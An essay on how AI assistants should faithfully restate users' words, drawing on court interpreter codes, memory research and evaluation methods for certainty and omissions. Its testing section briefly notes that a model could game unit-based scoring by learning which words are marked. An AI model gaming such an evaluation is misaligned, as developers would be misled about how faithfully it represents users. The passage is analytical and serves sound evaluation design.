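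The assistant may also be working for the other side. Askell and colleagues call those on whose behalf Claude acts its "principals", and they include both the business that deploys Claude and the person typing. When the driver complains to the hire company's assistant, the company is a principal with an interest in how the complaint reads. A court would be wary of an interpreter working for one of the litigants. Nobody can make the assistant neutral, so the case for strict fidelity in its notes is stronger than it would be for an independent interpreter, and the driver ought to get a copy of them.

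### When the user wants to sound better

Mock jurors in Hale's experiment rated polished renditions higher than faithful ones. If an assistant polishes one tenant's letter to a landlord and another tenant writes without help, the landlord may believe the first tenant for no good reason. On a strict view, the reader is entitled to the writer's real voice, just as jurors are entitled to the witness's.

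People have always had help with letters from friends, secretaries and lawyers, and few readers treat a formal letter as a sample of how its author talks. Better-off people could get this help long before AI assistants existed, and refusing it to everyone else for the sake of fairness would preserve that advantage. Speakers of African American English and other stigmatized varieties have the most to gain, because readers tend to judge them unfairly when they write in their own words. Angermeyer's objection to interpreters copying a witness's non-standard grammar is stronger for letters than for court testimony, because the letter writer has asked for the change.

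Users should decide questions of style. This fits OpenAI's account of human agency, which the company describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But a person who asks for correct spelling hasn't chosen to sound as formal as a solicitor. An assistant can show the user the choice by offering a lightly corrected version alongside a polished one.

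Some readers, such as language examiners, need the writer's unaided words. The Australian code recognizes that a psychologist does too when an assessment depends on how a patient expresses things. An assistant that knows a text is for such a reader should tell the user about this need before improving the text.

### When a machine does the interpreting

An assistant that works between two languages is doing an interpreter's job, so some American rules for interpreters apply directly. Rule 604 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an interpreter to be qualified and to give an oath or affirmation to make a true translation, and software can't swear an oath. In federal cases that the government brings, the Court Interpreters Act of 1978 requires judges to use a certified interpreter or, if none is reasonably available, another qualified one. Neither provision explicitly bans machines, but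 together they make it hard to use an unsupervised one to interpret for a witness in federal court.

Police encounters are less formal. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The translation was closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver allowed the search, and the trooper found drugs. A federal judge excluded the drugs as evidence because the government hadn't shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to. His apparent consent was a kind of read-back, but it couldn't confirm that he understood the trooper's request because he was answering the software's translation of it.

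Healthcare has a more explicit test. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Under a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these circumstances:

- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
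- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The last of these covers more than medical jargon. A patient who writes that their heart feels "kinda jumpy" is using non-literal language, and a translator would have to review it even if nothing urgent seemed to depend on it. For conversation, a provider that has to supply an interpreter must offer a qualified one, which the rule defines as someone who can interpret without changes, omissions or additions while preserving the speaker's tone, sentiment and emotional level.

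Under the department's test, whether a translation needs review depends on what is at stake and how easily the translation could go wrong. A patient's satisfaction with the machine version doesn't remove the need for review, which makes sense because the patient usually can't read the text in the other language.

The review requirement protects people with limited English, so it doesn't cover restatements from English into English. If a clinic uses software to translate discharge instructions into Spanish, a translator has to check them. But if the clinic's AI scribe changes an English-speaking patient's "about 7.7%" to "7.0%", the rule doesn't require anyone to compare the note with what the patient said.

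## Writing the rules for an assistant

The nine proposed rules below adapt clauses from interpreter codes to an assistant that restates its user. No court, professional body or AI company has adopted them as a set. They matter most for notes, summaries and hand-offs that the user won't see before somebody relies on them.

Even a capable model may need more specific rules than an instruction to be accurate. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to its output later, and that specific policies make its behavior more predictable. OpenAI also pairs many of its policies with one response that complies and one that doesn't, often for a borderline case. The table gives a similar pair for each rule.

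| Rule | The user writes | Faithful restatement | Restatement that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add nothing | Can I move my checkup to next week? | Patient asks to move their checkup to next week. | Patient apologizes and, because of a scheduling conflict, asks to move their checkup to next week. |
| 2. Omit nothing material, and in a summary name the kind of thing left out | The boiler's leaking again, third time since March. I'm in all day Friday. Your hold music is awful. | Boiler leaking, third time since March. Tenant in all day Friday. Left out: a comment on the phone line. | Boiler leaking. Tenant in all day Friday. |
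| 3. Keep each claim as certain as the user made it | I think I paid in May, but I'd have to check. | Customer thinks they paid in May but would have to check. | Customer says they paid in May. |
| 4. Keep who said what | My sister says the lock was already broken. I was at work. | Customer was at work. Their sister says the lock was already broken. | Customer reports that the lock was already broken. |
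| 5. Keep register and feeling, without mimicry | this is the THIRD parcel you lot have lost, i'm fuming | Customer is "fuming" that "you lot" have lost a third parcel. | Customer expressed dissatisfaction with repeated delivery issues. |
| 6. Keep the user's errors and contradictions, and raise them separately | Book me in for Tuesday, December 9, 2026. | Customer asked for "Tuesday, December 9, 2026". Assistant's note: that date is a Wednesday. | Customer asked for Wednesday, December 9, 2026. |
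| 7. Ask about an ambiguity, or leave it open | Tell Sam and Joe he can have my desk. | A question to the user: which of them can have it? | Joe, you can have the desk. |
| 8. Mark the assistant's own comments as its own | Ask the landlord if I can paint the bedroom. | Tenant asks if they can paint the bedroom. Assistant's note: the lease requires written consent. | Tenant asks for written consent to paint the bedroom, as the lease requires. |
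| 9. Correct a wrong restatement wherever it went | I said fifteen chairs, not fifty. | A message to the supplier: the customer ordered 15 chairs, and this morning's order for 50 was wrong. | The order on the user's screen changes to 15, but the supplier's copy stays at 50. |

### Adding and leaving out

The ban on additions comes from the first standard of the U.S. Courts, and most other codes have it too. Standard 13 of Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021) also forbids interpreters from ever inferring a witness's answer. If a lawyer asks a witness to clarify a direction, the interpreter has to put the question to the witness, even if the interpreter is sure what the witness meant.

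The apology and the scheduling conflict in the checkup example are inferences of this kind. Both are plausible, and neither matters much unless the clinic charges patients who move appointments for reasons it considers avoidable. As an exception, the assistant can add information the user didn't supply, such as an account number, if the recipient needs it and the note shows where it came from.

The codes are stricter about omissions than the proposed rule. But standard 9 of Indiana's code lets interpreters summarize proceedings when the court tells them to, for example during jury selection or a private discussion between the judge and the lawyers. The equivalent for an assistant is a request for a summary.

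The duty to name what is missing comes from California's standards for court interpreters. Lawyers in civil cases sometimes tell an interpreter not to interpret objections. Under California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025), the interpreter can then state on the record that interpreters normally interpret everything, and that they are leaving out objections and exchanges between the lawyers at a named lawyer's request. Readers of the transcript will know that something was left out, who asked for that, and roughly what it was.

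"Material" here means anything that could change what the reader does or what they think of the user. The repeated leaks are material because a landlord might send a different engineer to a boiler that has failed three times. The hold music isn't material, so a few words about it are enough.

Saying what was left out can itself reveal a secret. If an assistant ends a message to an employer with "Left out: medical details", the employer learns that there were medical details to leave out. In that case, the assistant should leave the notice out of the message and tell the user what it omitted.

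### Certainty and sources

The certainty rule forbids an assistant from making a user sound either more or less certain than they were. Under standard 2 of the Indiana code, an interpreter may not "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements". An assistant that turns "I think I paid in May" into "Customer says they paid in May" has improved the statement, and one that writes "Customer doesn't know whether they paid" has toned it down. Indiana's clause doesn't mention hedges. The proposed rule is more specific because models preserve certainty better when explicitly instructed to.

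The exception is new information from the user. If the customer checks a bank statement and confirms the payment, the assistant should drop "thinks". If the company's own records show the payment, the assistant can add that next to the customer's claim and name the records as the source.

None of these codes has a clause about secondhand claims. An interpreter who dropped "my sister says" would break the ban on omissions. The closest clause is Indiana's standard 10, which separates the interpreter's own remarks from the witness's testimony. An assistant has more speakers to distinguish, including the user, anyone the user quotes, and itself.

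An insurer who read "Customer reports that the lock was already broken" would take the customer for a witness and might later treat "I was at work" as a change of story. The wording would still be easy to defend, since the customer did pass the claim on. If the user doesn't want to name the sister, the assistant can write "a relative says", which still makes clear that the claim is secondhand.

### Manner, mistakes and ambiguity

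Indiana's second standard also requires interpreters to keep slang and obscenities and to convey the speaker's tone and emotions. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) allows interpreters to convey the emotion "in a slightly diminished form", since an interpreter who wept along with a witness might seem to be mocking them.

An assistant can convey a user's emotion without imitating it by quoting a word or two. Quoting "fuming" shows the delivery company how angry the customer is. If the assistant copied the customer's capitals and added its own exclamation marks, the customer would look ridiculous. The exception is when the user requests a different style, and asking for a formal letter is enough to count as a request.

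The rule about mistakes comes from Indiana's standard 13. Interpreters may not correct a witness's testimony "even if errors are obvious", and they may not correct wrong facts in a lawyer's question. In the booking example, the assistant can't tell whether the customer got the day or the date wrong, so a silent correction has a good chance of producing the wrong appointment. The rule also applies to contradictions, so if a user writes that a parcel arrived on Monday and later writes that it arrived on Thursday, the note should include both days.

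Unlike an interpreter, an assistant should raise the error, ideally with the user before anything is sent. It needn't raise spelling mistakes that can't affect the meaning. If a user asks for tidier text, the assistant can change "teh" to "the" without comment.

Indiana's standard 11 requires interpreters to tell the court when a term may be ambiguous in translation. Healthcare interpreters who follow NCIHC's draft guidance try to let the speakers clear up a misunderstanding themselves before stepping in. An assistant working in one language can also pass on the ambiguous words unchanged. That would be a poor choice for the desk, because Sam and Joe would both read the message and neither would know who "he" was.

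Sometimes nobody is available to answer a question because another program is processing the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encouraged clarifying questions only when a person was there to answer them, and otherwise told models to proceed despite some ambiguity. When nobody can answer, the assistant should copy the ambiguous phrase rather than pick a meaning.

### The assistant's own comments and errors

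When California's interpreters work by video, their screen name has to identify them as interpreters. In a written message, the label "Assistant's note" similarly identifies the assistant's own words. Without it, the landlord in the painting example would think the tenant knew about the consent clause, which could count against a tenant who had already painted the bedroom. The assistant doesn't need the label in an ordinary conversation with the user, who can see who is talking.

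Indiana's standard 12 sets out how to correct an error at different stages. An interpreter who is still at the witness stand identifies themselves for the record and corrects the error immediately. One who notices it after the testimony ends asks to speak to the judge and lawyers privately, explains the problem and makes the correction on the record. If someone else alleges an error, the judge first decides whether it is serious enough to correct, then hears evidence about the right interpretation. A judge who finds that the interpreter was wrong amends the record and, if necessary, tells the jury.

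An assistant likewise has to correct the text and notify everyone who has read it. Correcting the screen doesn't help the customer who ordered fifteen chairs if the supplier is already loading fifty. Developers therefore have to make the system record where each restatement goes, because the assistant can't send corrections without that record. If a copy is out of reach, for example in another company's files, the assistant should let the user know who has it. The assistant can fix a slip without telling anyone if it changed neither the meaning nor how the user comes across.

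### A request to sound more confident

Suppose a job applicant writes, "I think I'd be good at running the stockroom. I've sort of done it when Dana was off," and asks the assistant to make this sound more confident. The request conflicts with the certainty rule.

The first sentence is the applicant's opinion of their own ability. The assistant can change it to "I would be good at running the stockroom" because the applicant asked for confidence and employers don't expect a neutral estimate in a job application.

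The second sentence is about something that happened, and only the applicant knows what "sort of" covers. "I ran the stockroom in Dana's absence" might be accurate or a large exaggeration, so the assistant should ask what the applicant did. If they handled the deliveries for two weeks in June, the letter can say so, which will sound more confident than the original without claiming anything extra.

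If the applicant doesn't want to answer questions, the assistant can write "I have done some of this work when Dana was away" and point out that a specific example would be stronger. If the applicant replies that they did run the stockroom, the assistant can restate that firmer claim because the applicant made it. If the assistant has good reason to think the claim is false, rules on restatement can't settle whether it should help, because that is a question about helping with deception.

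### A summary with a tight word limit

A repair firm or police force might limit the summary at the top of a report to ten words. A user writes: "The padlock's gone from my shed and I think there's a drill missing. My neighbor's son says he saw someone there about midnight."

One ten-word summary would be "Intruder seen at midnight; padlock and drill stolen from shed." It covers every topic in the message but gets most of them wrong. It turns "someone" into an intruder, states the son's account as fact, and drops the word "about". It also lists both the padlock and the drill as stolen, although the padlock was gone and the drill was only possibly missing.

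A better one, also ten words long, is "Shed padlock gone, drill possibly missing. Witness account left out." When space runs out, the assistant should cut whole claims and keep the qualifications on the rest. Readers can look up a witness account if they know it was left out, but the word "stolen" gives them no reason to check whether the user was sure.

But the reader doesn't immediately learn about the midnight visitor, which may be the most urgent part of the report. An assistant could decide that the sighting matters more and leave out the drill instead. Either way, it has to judge what is important. Companies can reduce the problem by not counting the notice about omissions toward the word limit, and by linking the summary to the original message.

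### Abusive language in a message to pass on

A user tells the assistant, "Tell Martin he's a thieving rat and I want my ladder back by Saturday." An interpreter would have to pass on the insult. In an example from Nevada's commentary, a defendant shouts obscenities at a witness, and the interpreter must interpret everything for the court even though doing so won't help the defense.

But the witness in Nevada would hear the shouting with or without an interpreter, while Martin will read only what the assistant sends. An assistant also has time to check before sending. It should show the user the exact message and ask once whether to send all of it or just the demand for the ladder. If the user wants all of it, the assistant should send it as written, unless the company that runs the service doesn't allow insults.

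The assistant must not send "Could I have my ladder back by Saturday?" and then tell the user that it has passed on their message. The user would believe that Martin knew how angry they were, but Martin wouldn't know that they had accused him of theft.

AI companies have their own policies on abuse. In an example from OpenAI's 2026 article, a model should generally agree to insult a user who asks for a "roast", because the request overrides a default against abuse. Martin's case is harder because he hasn't asked for anything, and a company could reasonably decide that its assistant won't deliver insults to third parties. The assistant should then tell the user that it won't pass on the insults and offer to send the demand without them.

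If a customer complaining to a company uses a racial slur about a driver, the manager needs to know that it happened but often doesn't need to read the word. The assistant can write "Customer used a racial slur about the driver" so the manager knows what it left out. But a manager trying to decide whether "I'll be waiting for him" is a threat needs the customer's exact words.

### Which rules the user can override

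OpenAI's 2026 article separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. A user can change some defaults, such as tone, implicitly. Others, such as truthfulness, require an explicit instruction, so that they don't "quietly drift based on vibes". In the 2025 Model Spec, changing only what the user asked to change was a default that only an explicit instruction could override.

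The nine rules could fit into the same scheme.

| Rules | Can the user override them? |
|---|---|
| Register and feeling | Yes, even by implication, as when they ask for a cover letter |
| Additions, omissions, certainty, errors, ambiguity | Yes, with an explicit request about that feature |
| Who said what, the assistant's own comments, corrections | No, though they can ask the assistant not to name a source |

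The last three protect people other than the user. A user can decide how to present their own claims, but they can't consent on the landlord's behalf to a message that makes the assistant's comment look like the tenant's. The user's permission also doesn't make it fair to attribute a claim to a sister who never made it.

The scheme has a weakness when a company deploys the assistant. Under the 2025 Model Spec, developers ranked above users and could override any default that users could. A van-hire company could therefore tell its assistant to write "customer confirmed" whenever a customer said "I think". OpenAI has updated the document since, including in August 2026, so the details may have changed. But any scheme that ranks the business above the customer has this problem.

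Companies should be able to make the certainty rule stricter in notes about their customers, but only the customer should be able to relax it. OpenAI may resist setting a limit that developers can't override, because it keeps such limits mostly for serious dangers such as catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking. A promise to customers in the company's terms of service would be weaker, but easier to get.

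Under Fairfax County's *Code of Responsibility for Interpreters*, an interpreter whose client wants them to break the rules explains their duties and, if the client persists, takes the matter to a judge or another responsible official. An assistant normally has nobody comparable to appeal to, but it can refuse to write a misleading sentence and put the customer's own words in the note instead.

### Read-backs and what people miss

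If users reliably caught mistakes in read-backs, the other rules would matter less. The closest research on this comes from forensic psychologists, who have tested whether witnesses notice when someone changes their statements.

In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (2017), Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach showed 101 people, nearly all students, a short film of an assault at a bus stop. The participants typed an account of it. An experimenter then secretly changed up to four details, such as a bystander's hair color or what the attacker did to the victim. Later the participants reread their statements and answered questions about ten details, including the altered ones. A final questionnaire gave them another chance to report anything suspicious.

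| Time before rereading | Participants | Changes noticed at the time | Including those reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 29 | 74% | 89% |
| 48 hours | 40 | 75% | 88% |
| One month | 32 | 37% | 54% |

The third column is the relevant one for a read-back, because an assistant usually acts as soon as the user says yes. Even within half an hour, people who had typed the statement themselves missed about a quarter of the changes. Poor memory of the film doesn't explain this, since at least 97% of the details in question had been correct in their original accounts.

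Participants missed some changes much more often than others. After a month, they eventually reported 72% of the changes to how the attacker had pushed the victim, but noticed only 10% of the changes in which two bystanders walked with their bikes instead of cycling away.

A user checking a read-back might catch more errors than these witnesses, who read their statements as a reminder and didn't know to look for errors. But an interviewer asked the witnesses specifically about the altered details, which helps more than a "Confirm" button does. The experiments changed only facts, so they don't show how often people notice a missing "I think", which seems likely to be harder to spot than a change of hair color.

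Reading a statement aloud to someone is an especially poor way to have them check it. Sagana and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Christianson and others in which an experimenter made six changes while transcribing people's spoken accounts, then asked them to look for mistakes. People who read the statement themselves caught 71.6% of the changes, while those who heard the experimenter read it caught 15%. A voice assistant that reads an order back relies on the weaker method.

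The same thing happened in a real case described in *'This Is the Person You Selected'* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014). A witness at a police lineup said, "I think it's number six." The officer running the lineup kept the hedge but wrote the suspect's number, "I think it's number seven", and read the sentence back. Neither the witness nor the solicitor who was present objected. The defendant's solicitor discovered the mistake two years later, while reviewing the tapes for an appeal.

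People also overestimate how much they would notice. In a 2005 experiment that Sagana and colleagues describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. The participants missed 87% of the swaps, yet most were confident that they would notice one. In the first of the 2014 experiments, seven of 34 people never noticed a similar swap, and six of those seven said they would have noticed one. A user who feels sure about a read-back may be just as wrong, although checking a sentence isn't the same as choosing a photograph.

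A missed error can also change what the user remembers. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* describes University of California research in which people failed to notice changes to their own testimony and sometimes formed false memories matching the altered version. If the van driver approves a report that the brakes had been soft since Tuesday, he may later remember it that way. His agreement would then be poor evidence that the report was right.

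These findings suggest ways to improve read-backs, though they would need testing with assistants' users. The assistant should show the read-back immediately and in writing, next to the user's message, with any changed words marked. It should ask about the detail that matters most, because "Is this correct?" is easy to answer without reading. For the van driver, it could ask, "You wrote 'maybe since Tuesday'. Are you sure about the day, or should the report keep the 'maybe'?" It shouldn't treat silence as a yes. The company should keep the original message after the user confirms the restatement, because only the tapes revealed the lineup error.

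## Testing an assistant's restatements

Courts test interpreters by comparing what a candidate says with a fixed source. Developers can use much of this method to check whether an assistant follows rules like these. They would also need to measure certainty separately, which the court exams don't do, and make sure that an assistant can't earn a high score just by copying the user's words.

### Marked words and descriptive bands

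The National Center for State Courts' *Court Interpreter Oral Examination* (2012), a guide for candidates revised in 2020, describes an exam graded by scoring units, which are words or phrases marked in advance in a test passage. The candidate earns a point for each unit the rendition preserves. A candidate who renders "June 16, 2019" as June 15 loses the point. "Yeah" can also be a unit, because it means the same as "yes" but makes a different impression.

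The exam has 215 units: 75 in simultaneous interpreting, 90 in consecutive interpreting and 50 in sight translation. Candidates need 70% on each part, so a candidate can miss 27 of the 90 consecutive units and still pass.

Two graders score each unit independently. If they disagree, they consult a scoring dictionary, which lists renditions that earlier graders accepted or rejected. If they still can't agree, the candidate gets the point. According to New Jersey Courts' *How are the interpreter tests graded?*, that state likewise counts a unit as wrong only if every examiner thinks it is.

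The federal exam, which covers only Spanish, has a higher pass mark of 80%. Three graders score each section and a lead grader checks their work, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2024). U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreters* announced a sitting for August 2026 with room for 400 candidates. The exam's units fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of units | Examples |
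|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | 27% | Verb forms, words that look alike in both languages but differ in meaning |
| Vocabulary | 45% | Everyday words, legal terms, idioms, slang |
| Conservation | 28% | Register, numbers, names, modifiers, words that are easy to drop because of their position |

Grammar and vocabulary units mainly test whether a candidate knows both languages well enough. An assistant restating English in English should have less trouble with this, so its test should consist mostly of conservation units.

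The test should also have a category for hedges, because hedges and hesitations have the best-documented effect on how listeners judge a witness. The National Center for State Courts' *Common Oral Interpreting Exam Performance Deficiencies* (2021) describes the ten categories of unit in the state exams, and none is for hedges. An exam writer could mark "maybe" as a modifier or as a word that is easy to drop, but the categories don't guarantee that any hedges will appear.

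Graders ignore everything outside the marked units, so a candidate can garble the words on either side of a unit without losing a point, as Hewitt (1995) concedes in *Court Interpretation*. Hewitt argues that if the exam writers have chosen the units well, candidates who make mistakes in unmarked passages will make proportionally as many in marked ones.

Experience with human candidates seems to support this. The state exam used to include a grade for overall performance. According to the Judicial Council of California's *California’s Assessment of the Consortium for Language Access in the Courts’ Exams* (2010), the consortium of states that ran the exam dropped that grade because no candidate had ever rendered the units correctly without having the necessary language skills. But a model trained on the marked passages might, in effect, have learned which words are units, which human candidates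 don't know.

In Australia, NAATI, which certifies interpreters, grades candidates against descriptions instead of marked words. At least two examiners place each performance in one of five bands for meaning, interpreting technique, delivery and language, and candidates must reach Band 2 or better on all four. Under NAATI's *Assessment Rubrics* (2024), a candidate who makes minor distortions can still reach Band 2 for meaning, but one distortion, omission or addition that critically affects the purpose of the communication means Band 3, a fail. In consecutive interpreting, a candidate can also fail on delivery for not conveying the speaker's tone and style. NAATI's *Assessment Rubric* (2024) for legal specialists applies similar bands to cross-examination.

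Suppose a witness says "two" and the candidate says "twenty". The candidate loses one point out of 215 in a state exam, but an Australian examiner could fail them for it. Those examiners have to decide what counts as critical, though, while two graders with a scoring dictionary will usually agree about "twenty".

Evidence on which method is better is limited. In *Using analytic rating scales to assess English–Chinese bi-directional interpreting*, Han notes that few studies have tested whether rating scales for interpreting work and whether their users are reliable. In *Error deduction and descriptors*, Turner, Lai and Huang compared NAATI's earlier system of deducting marks for errors with a British descriptive scale for written translation, and found that the results correlated highly. The two methods therefore seem to rank translators similarly, but the same people might not fail under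 both.

A test of an assistant's restatements can combine scoring units with a rule about critical errors. The units give counts that a developer can compare between models, and the rule prevents a high count from making up for even one dangerous mistake.

### Collecting the messages and marking the units

Exam writers start with real language, such as the court transcripts used for the state exams (National Center for State Courts, *Oral Exam Development Information*, 2020). They then edit each passage until it contains enough units of every type, according to Hewitt.

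A developer can likewise start with messages from users who have agreed to take part, remove private details, and add messages containing any feature that is too rare. The set needs plenty of hedges, numbers, claims that come from someone else, contradictions and non-standard grammar. Some messages should combine several of these, because a model that keeps a single "maybe" may still drop one when there are three.

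A set like this will probably produce more errors than everyday use does, because many ordinary messages contain nothing to distort. For example, "Please cancel my order" contains no hedge that the assistant could drop. Belem and colleagues similarly selected half of their 800 radiology sentences for having at least one expression of uncertainty. The developer should therefore also test a random sample of ordinary messages and report the two results separately. The difficult set is better for comparing models, while the random sample better shows how many users a model misrepresents.

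Two people should mark the units independently, before anyone has seen a restatement. Otherwise they might unconsciously choose words that the model kept. They should also record which claim each hedge belongs to. If a user says "I think I paid in May, and the form was definitely blue", a restatement that makes the color doubtful and the payment definite has the same number of hedges but reverses which claim is uncertain.

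Each unit needs a short scoring dictionary. For "I think", it might list "thinks" and "believes" as acceptable and "says" and "confirms" as unacceptable. The markers should then try the test on a few restatements and replace units that cause confusion, as the federal exam's writers do after field tests.

### Scoring the restatements

The test should use the same instructions and settings as the product, with separate runs for read-backs, summaries, stored memories and hand-offs. The developer should use one restatement per message for the main score. Two hundred restatements of 50 messages contain less information than restatements of 200 different messages, because a model may make the same mistake each time it restates the same text. To measure the model's consistency, the developer can run some messages several times and report those results separately.

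Graders who don't know which model wrote a restatement mark each unit as kept, dropped or changed. They also have to read the rest of the restatement for additions, because no one can list those in advance. They count changes of register separately, and decide whether any error is critical, meaning it could seriously affect what the reader does or what they think of the user.

If two graders disagree about whether a restatement changed a unit, the developer should count it as a possible error and ask a third person to review it. Court exams instead give candidates the benefit of the doubt, which is fair to a person whose livelihood depends on passing, but an assistant has no livelihood and an unnoticed error harms the user.

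Unit scores don't fully measure certainty. A restatement can keep "maybe" but strengthen the verb beside it, or drop "I think" and express the same doubt in other words. So the developer also needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide which of two texts sounds surer. The judge should see each pair without labels and in both orders, as in Belem's experiments. If it favors the same text both times but by different amounts, the developer can record the smaller difference.

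Belem and colleagues tried older language models that give each text a certainty score, so that two texts can be compared by subtracting one score from the other. These models gave nearly everything a high score, so they couldn't reliably separate fairly certain texts from very certain ones. Belem's judge also had to identify the words affecting certainty in each text before comparing them, which makes its mistakes easier to find.

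When an assistant's restatement is a note about the user, a judge can easily guess which text is the original, even without labels, if one begins "I think" and the other begins "Customer thinks". The developer can reduce this problem by putting the source into the third person before showing it to the judge, leaving the rest of the wording unchanged.

The comparison also works best one claim at a time. Belem's team validated their scale only for pairs that express the same underlying claim. If a restatement drops one claim and invents another, a judge comparing the whole texts might react to the new content rather than the change in certainty.

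The developer should then check the judge against people. People agree only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds, so several should rate each pair, and the sample should include pairs in which the judge found no change. Some pairs should have known answers, such as a sentence with its "maybe" removed and another with "maybe" changed to "perhaps". These pairs show how often the judge misses a real change or reports one that isn't there. The developer can also ask the people who wrote the messages, "Does this make you sound more sure than you were?", which is more likely to expose a problem than asking whether the restatement is correct.

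### Entailment and question answering

Developers may already have automatic measures of whether a summary is faithful to its source. Common ones use either entailment or question answering. Both help check facts, but neither covers everything in an interpreter's standard.

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment measure uses a model to estimate whether the source entails each sentence of the restatement. "I paid in May" doesn't entail "Customer paid in May by card", so the measure should flag the mention of a card. It should also flag "Customer paid in May" when the user wrote "I think I paid in May", because the user could be wrong. A model that has learned mainly to spot conflicting facts might miss this.

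Omissions are a bigger problem, because a summary that accurately covers only half of the source still passes, since the source entails every sentence in it. Lowered certainty also passes. "The customer paid" entails "the customer may have paid", so an assistant could add "may have" to every claim and still get a perfect score. The developer could reverse the measure and check whether the restatement entails the source, which would catch both problems but also penalize every summary that legitimately left something out.

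A question-answering measure generates questions, answers them from both the source and the restatement, and compares the answers. Questions based on the source can reveal omissions, and questions based on the restatement can reveal additions. But the measure can miss a change in certainty, because "When did the customer pay?" gets the answer "May" whether or not the customer was sure. A developer could add "How sure is the customer?", but would then need a way to compare answers such as "fairly sure" and "not certain", which is the same task the judge has.

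Contradictions are also a problem for measures that allow only one correct answer. If a user gives two different days for a delivery, a restatement that mentions only one of them may pass.

The table shows what each measure should detect if the models behind it make no mistakes.

| Change in the restatement | Entailment, from source to restatement | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Added fact | Yes | Yes, with questions based on the restatement |
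| Dropped fact | No | Yes, with questions based on the source |
| Raised certainty | Yes | Only if a question asks about certainty |
| Lowered certainty | No | Only if a question asks about certainty |
| Someone else's claim presented as the user's | Yes | Only if a question asks who made the claim |
| Changed register | No | No |

Both measures can be run on many more restatements than people could read, so it makes sense to use them to find likely additions and omissions for graders to check. A high score on either measure isn't evidence that an assistant preserved its users' doubts or their way of speaking.

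### One message, two notes

Suppose a clinic's assistant asks a patient how many painkillers they have taken today and when. The patient writes: "I think I took two, maybe around nine. My sister says three, but she wasn't really there."

One model writes note A for a nurse: "Patient took two painkillers at 9 p.m. Sister says three." Another writes note B: "Patient thinks they took two painkillers, maybe around nine. Sister says three but wasn't there."

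| Unit | What it conveys | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I think | Doubt about the number | Dropped | Kept |
| two | The patient's number | Kept | Kept |
| maybe | Doubt about the time | Dropped | Kept |
| around | The time is approximate | Dropped | Kept |
| nine | The time | Kept | Kept |
| My sister says | Who made the other claim | Kept | Kept |
| three | The sister's number | Kept | Kept |
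| wasn't there | A reason to doubt the sister | Dropped | Kept |
| really | A limit on that reason | Dropped | Dropped |
| **Score** | | **4 of 9 (44%)** | **8 of 9 (89%)** |

The contradiction doesn't need its own unit. Each note preserves it by giving both numbers and making clear which one came from the sister.

Note A also has an addition, "p.m.", that doesn't show up in the unit score. The patient could have meant nine in the morning. A nurse working out when the next dose is safe could be wrong by twelve hours, so this error is critical.

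A judge who compares the claims one at a time should find that note A makes the patient sound more certain about both the number and the time. It also makes the sister's claim look stronger, because the nurse doesn't learn there was reason to doubt it.

Note B is much better, but dropping "really" is a more serious error than the score reflects. Someone who "wasn't really there" might have been in the next room or arrived halfway through. Note B describes the sister as absent, which makes it easier for the nurse to dismiss her higher number. If the sister was right, the patient has taken more medicine than the nurse thinks. Keeping "really" would have avoided this, and asking the patient how much the sister saw would have been better still.

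A third model might write: "Patient thinks they took ten painkillers, maybe around nine. Sister says three but wasn't really there." This note also keeps eight of the nine units, so its unit score would meet either court exam's pass mark, although it reports a possible overdose that nobody mentioned. Under a rule like NAATI's, the "ten" alone would make it fail.

### Two hundred restatements

Now suppose that the developer runs 200 different messages through one model. The judge finds that 30 restatements raised certainty, 10 lowered it and 160 left it unchanged. The distortion rate is

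$$\hat p = \frac{30 + 10}{200} = 0.20$$

Another 200 messages would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where n is the number of restatements and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a rate of 0.20 and 200 restatements, it runs from about 15% to 26%. If a rival model scored 17% on a similar test, the developer couldn't conclude that the rival was better.

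Across 40 shifts in certainty, the model raised it three times as often as it lowered it. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 450 tests, so the model almost certainly tends to raise certainty. The true ratio is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5:1 to 6:1.

The interval assumes that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that it wrongly reports a shift in 13% of unchanged pairs and detects 95% of real shifts, which is roughly how an early version of Belem's judge performed on pairs with known answers. If t is the true distortion rate, then

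$$0.20 = 0.95t + 0.13(1 - t)$$

and t is about 8.5%. More than half of the apparent distortion would be the judge's mistakes. The same correction changes the interval from 15–26% to roughly 2–16%, before allowing for any uncertainty about the judge's own error rates. A developer who reports 20% without testing the judge could therefore be badly wrong. This is the main reason to include pairs with known answers.

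### When the average looks fine

Developers may be tempted to combine the shifts into one average. If an increase counts as +1, a decrease as −1 and no change as 0, the model's average is

$$\frac{30 - 10}{200} = +0.10$$

The average change in certainty can look close to perfect even when one restatement in five misrepresents how sure somebody was. A model that raised certainty in 50 of 200 restatements and lowered it by the same amount in another 50 would have an average of zero while distorting half of them. Developers should report the increases and decreases separately, along with the total.

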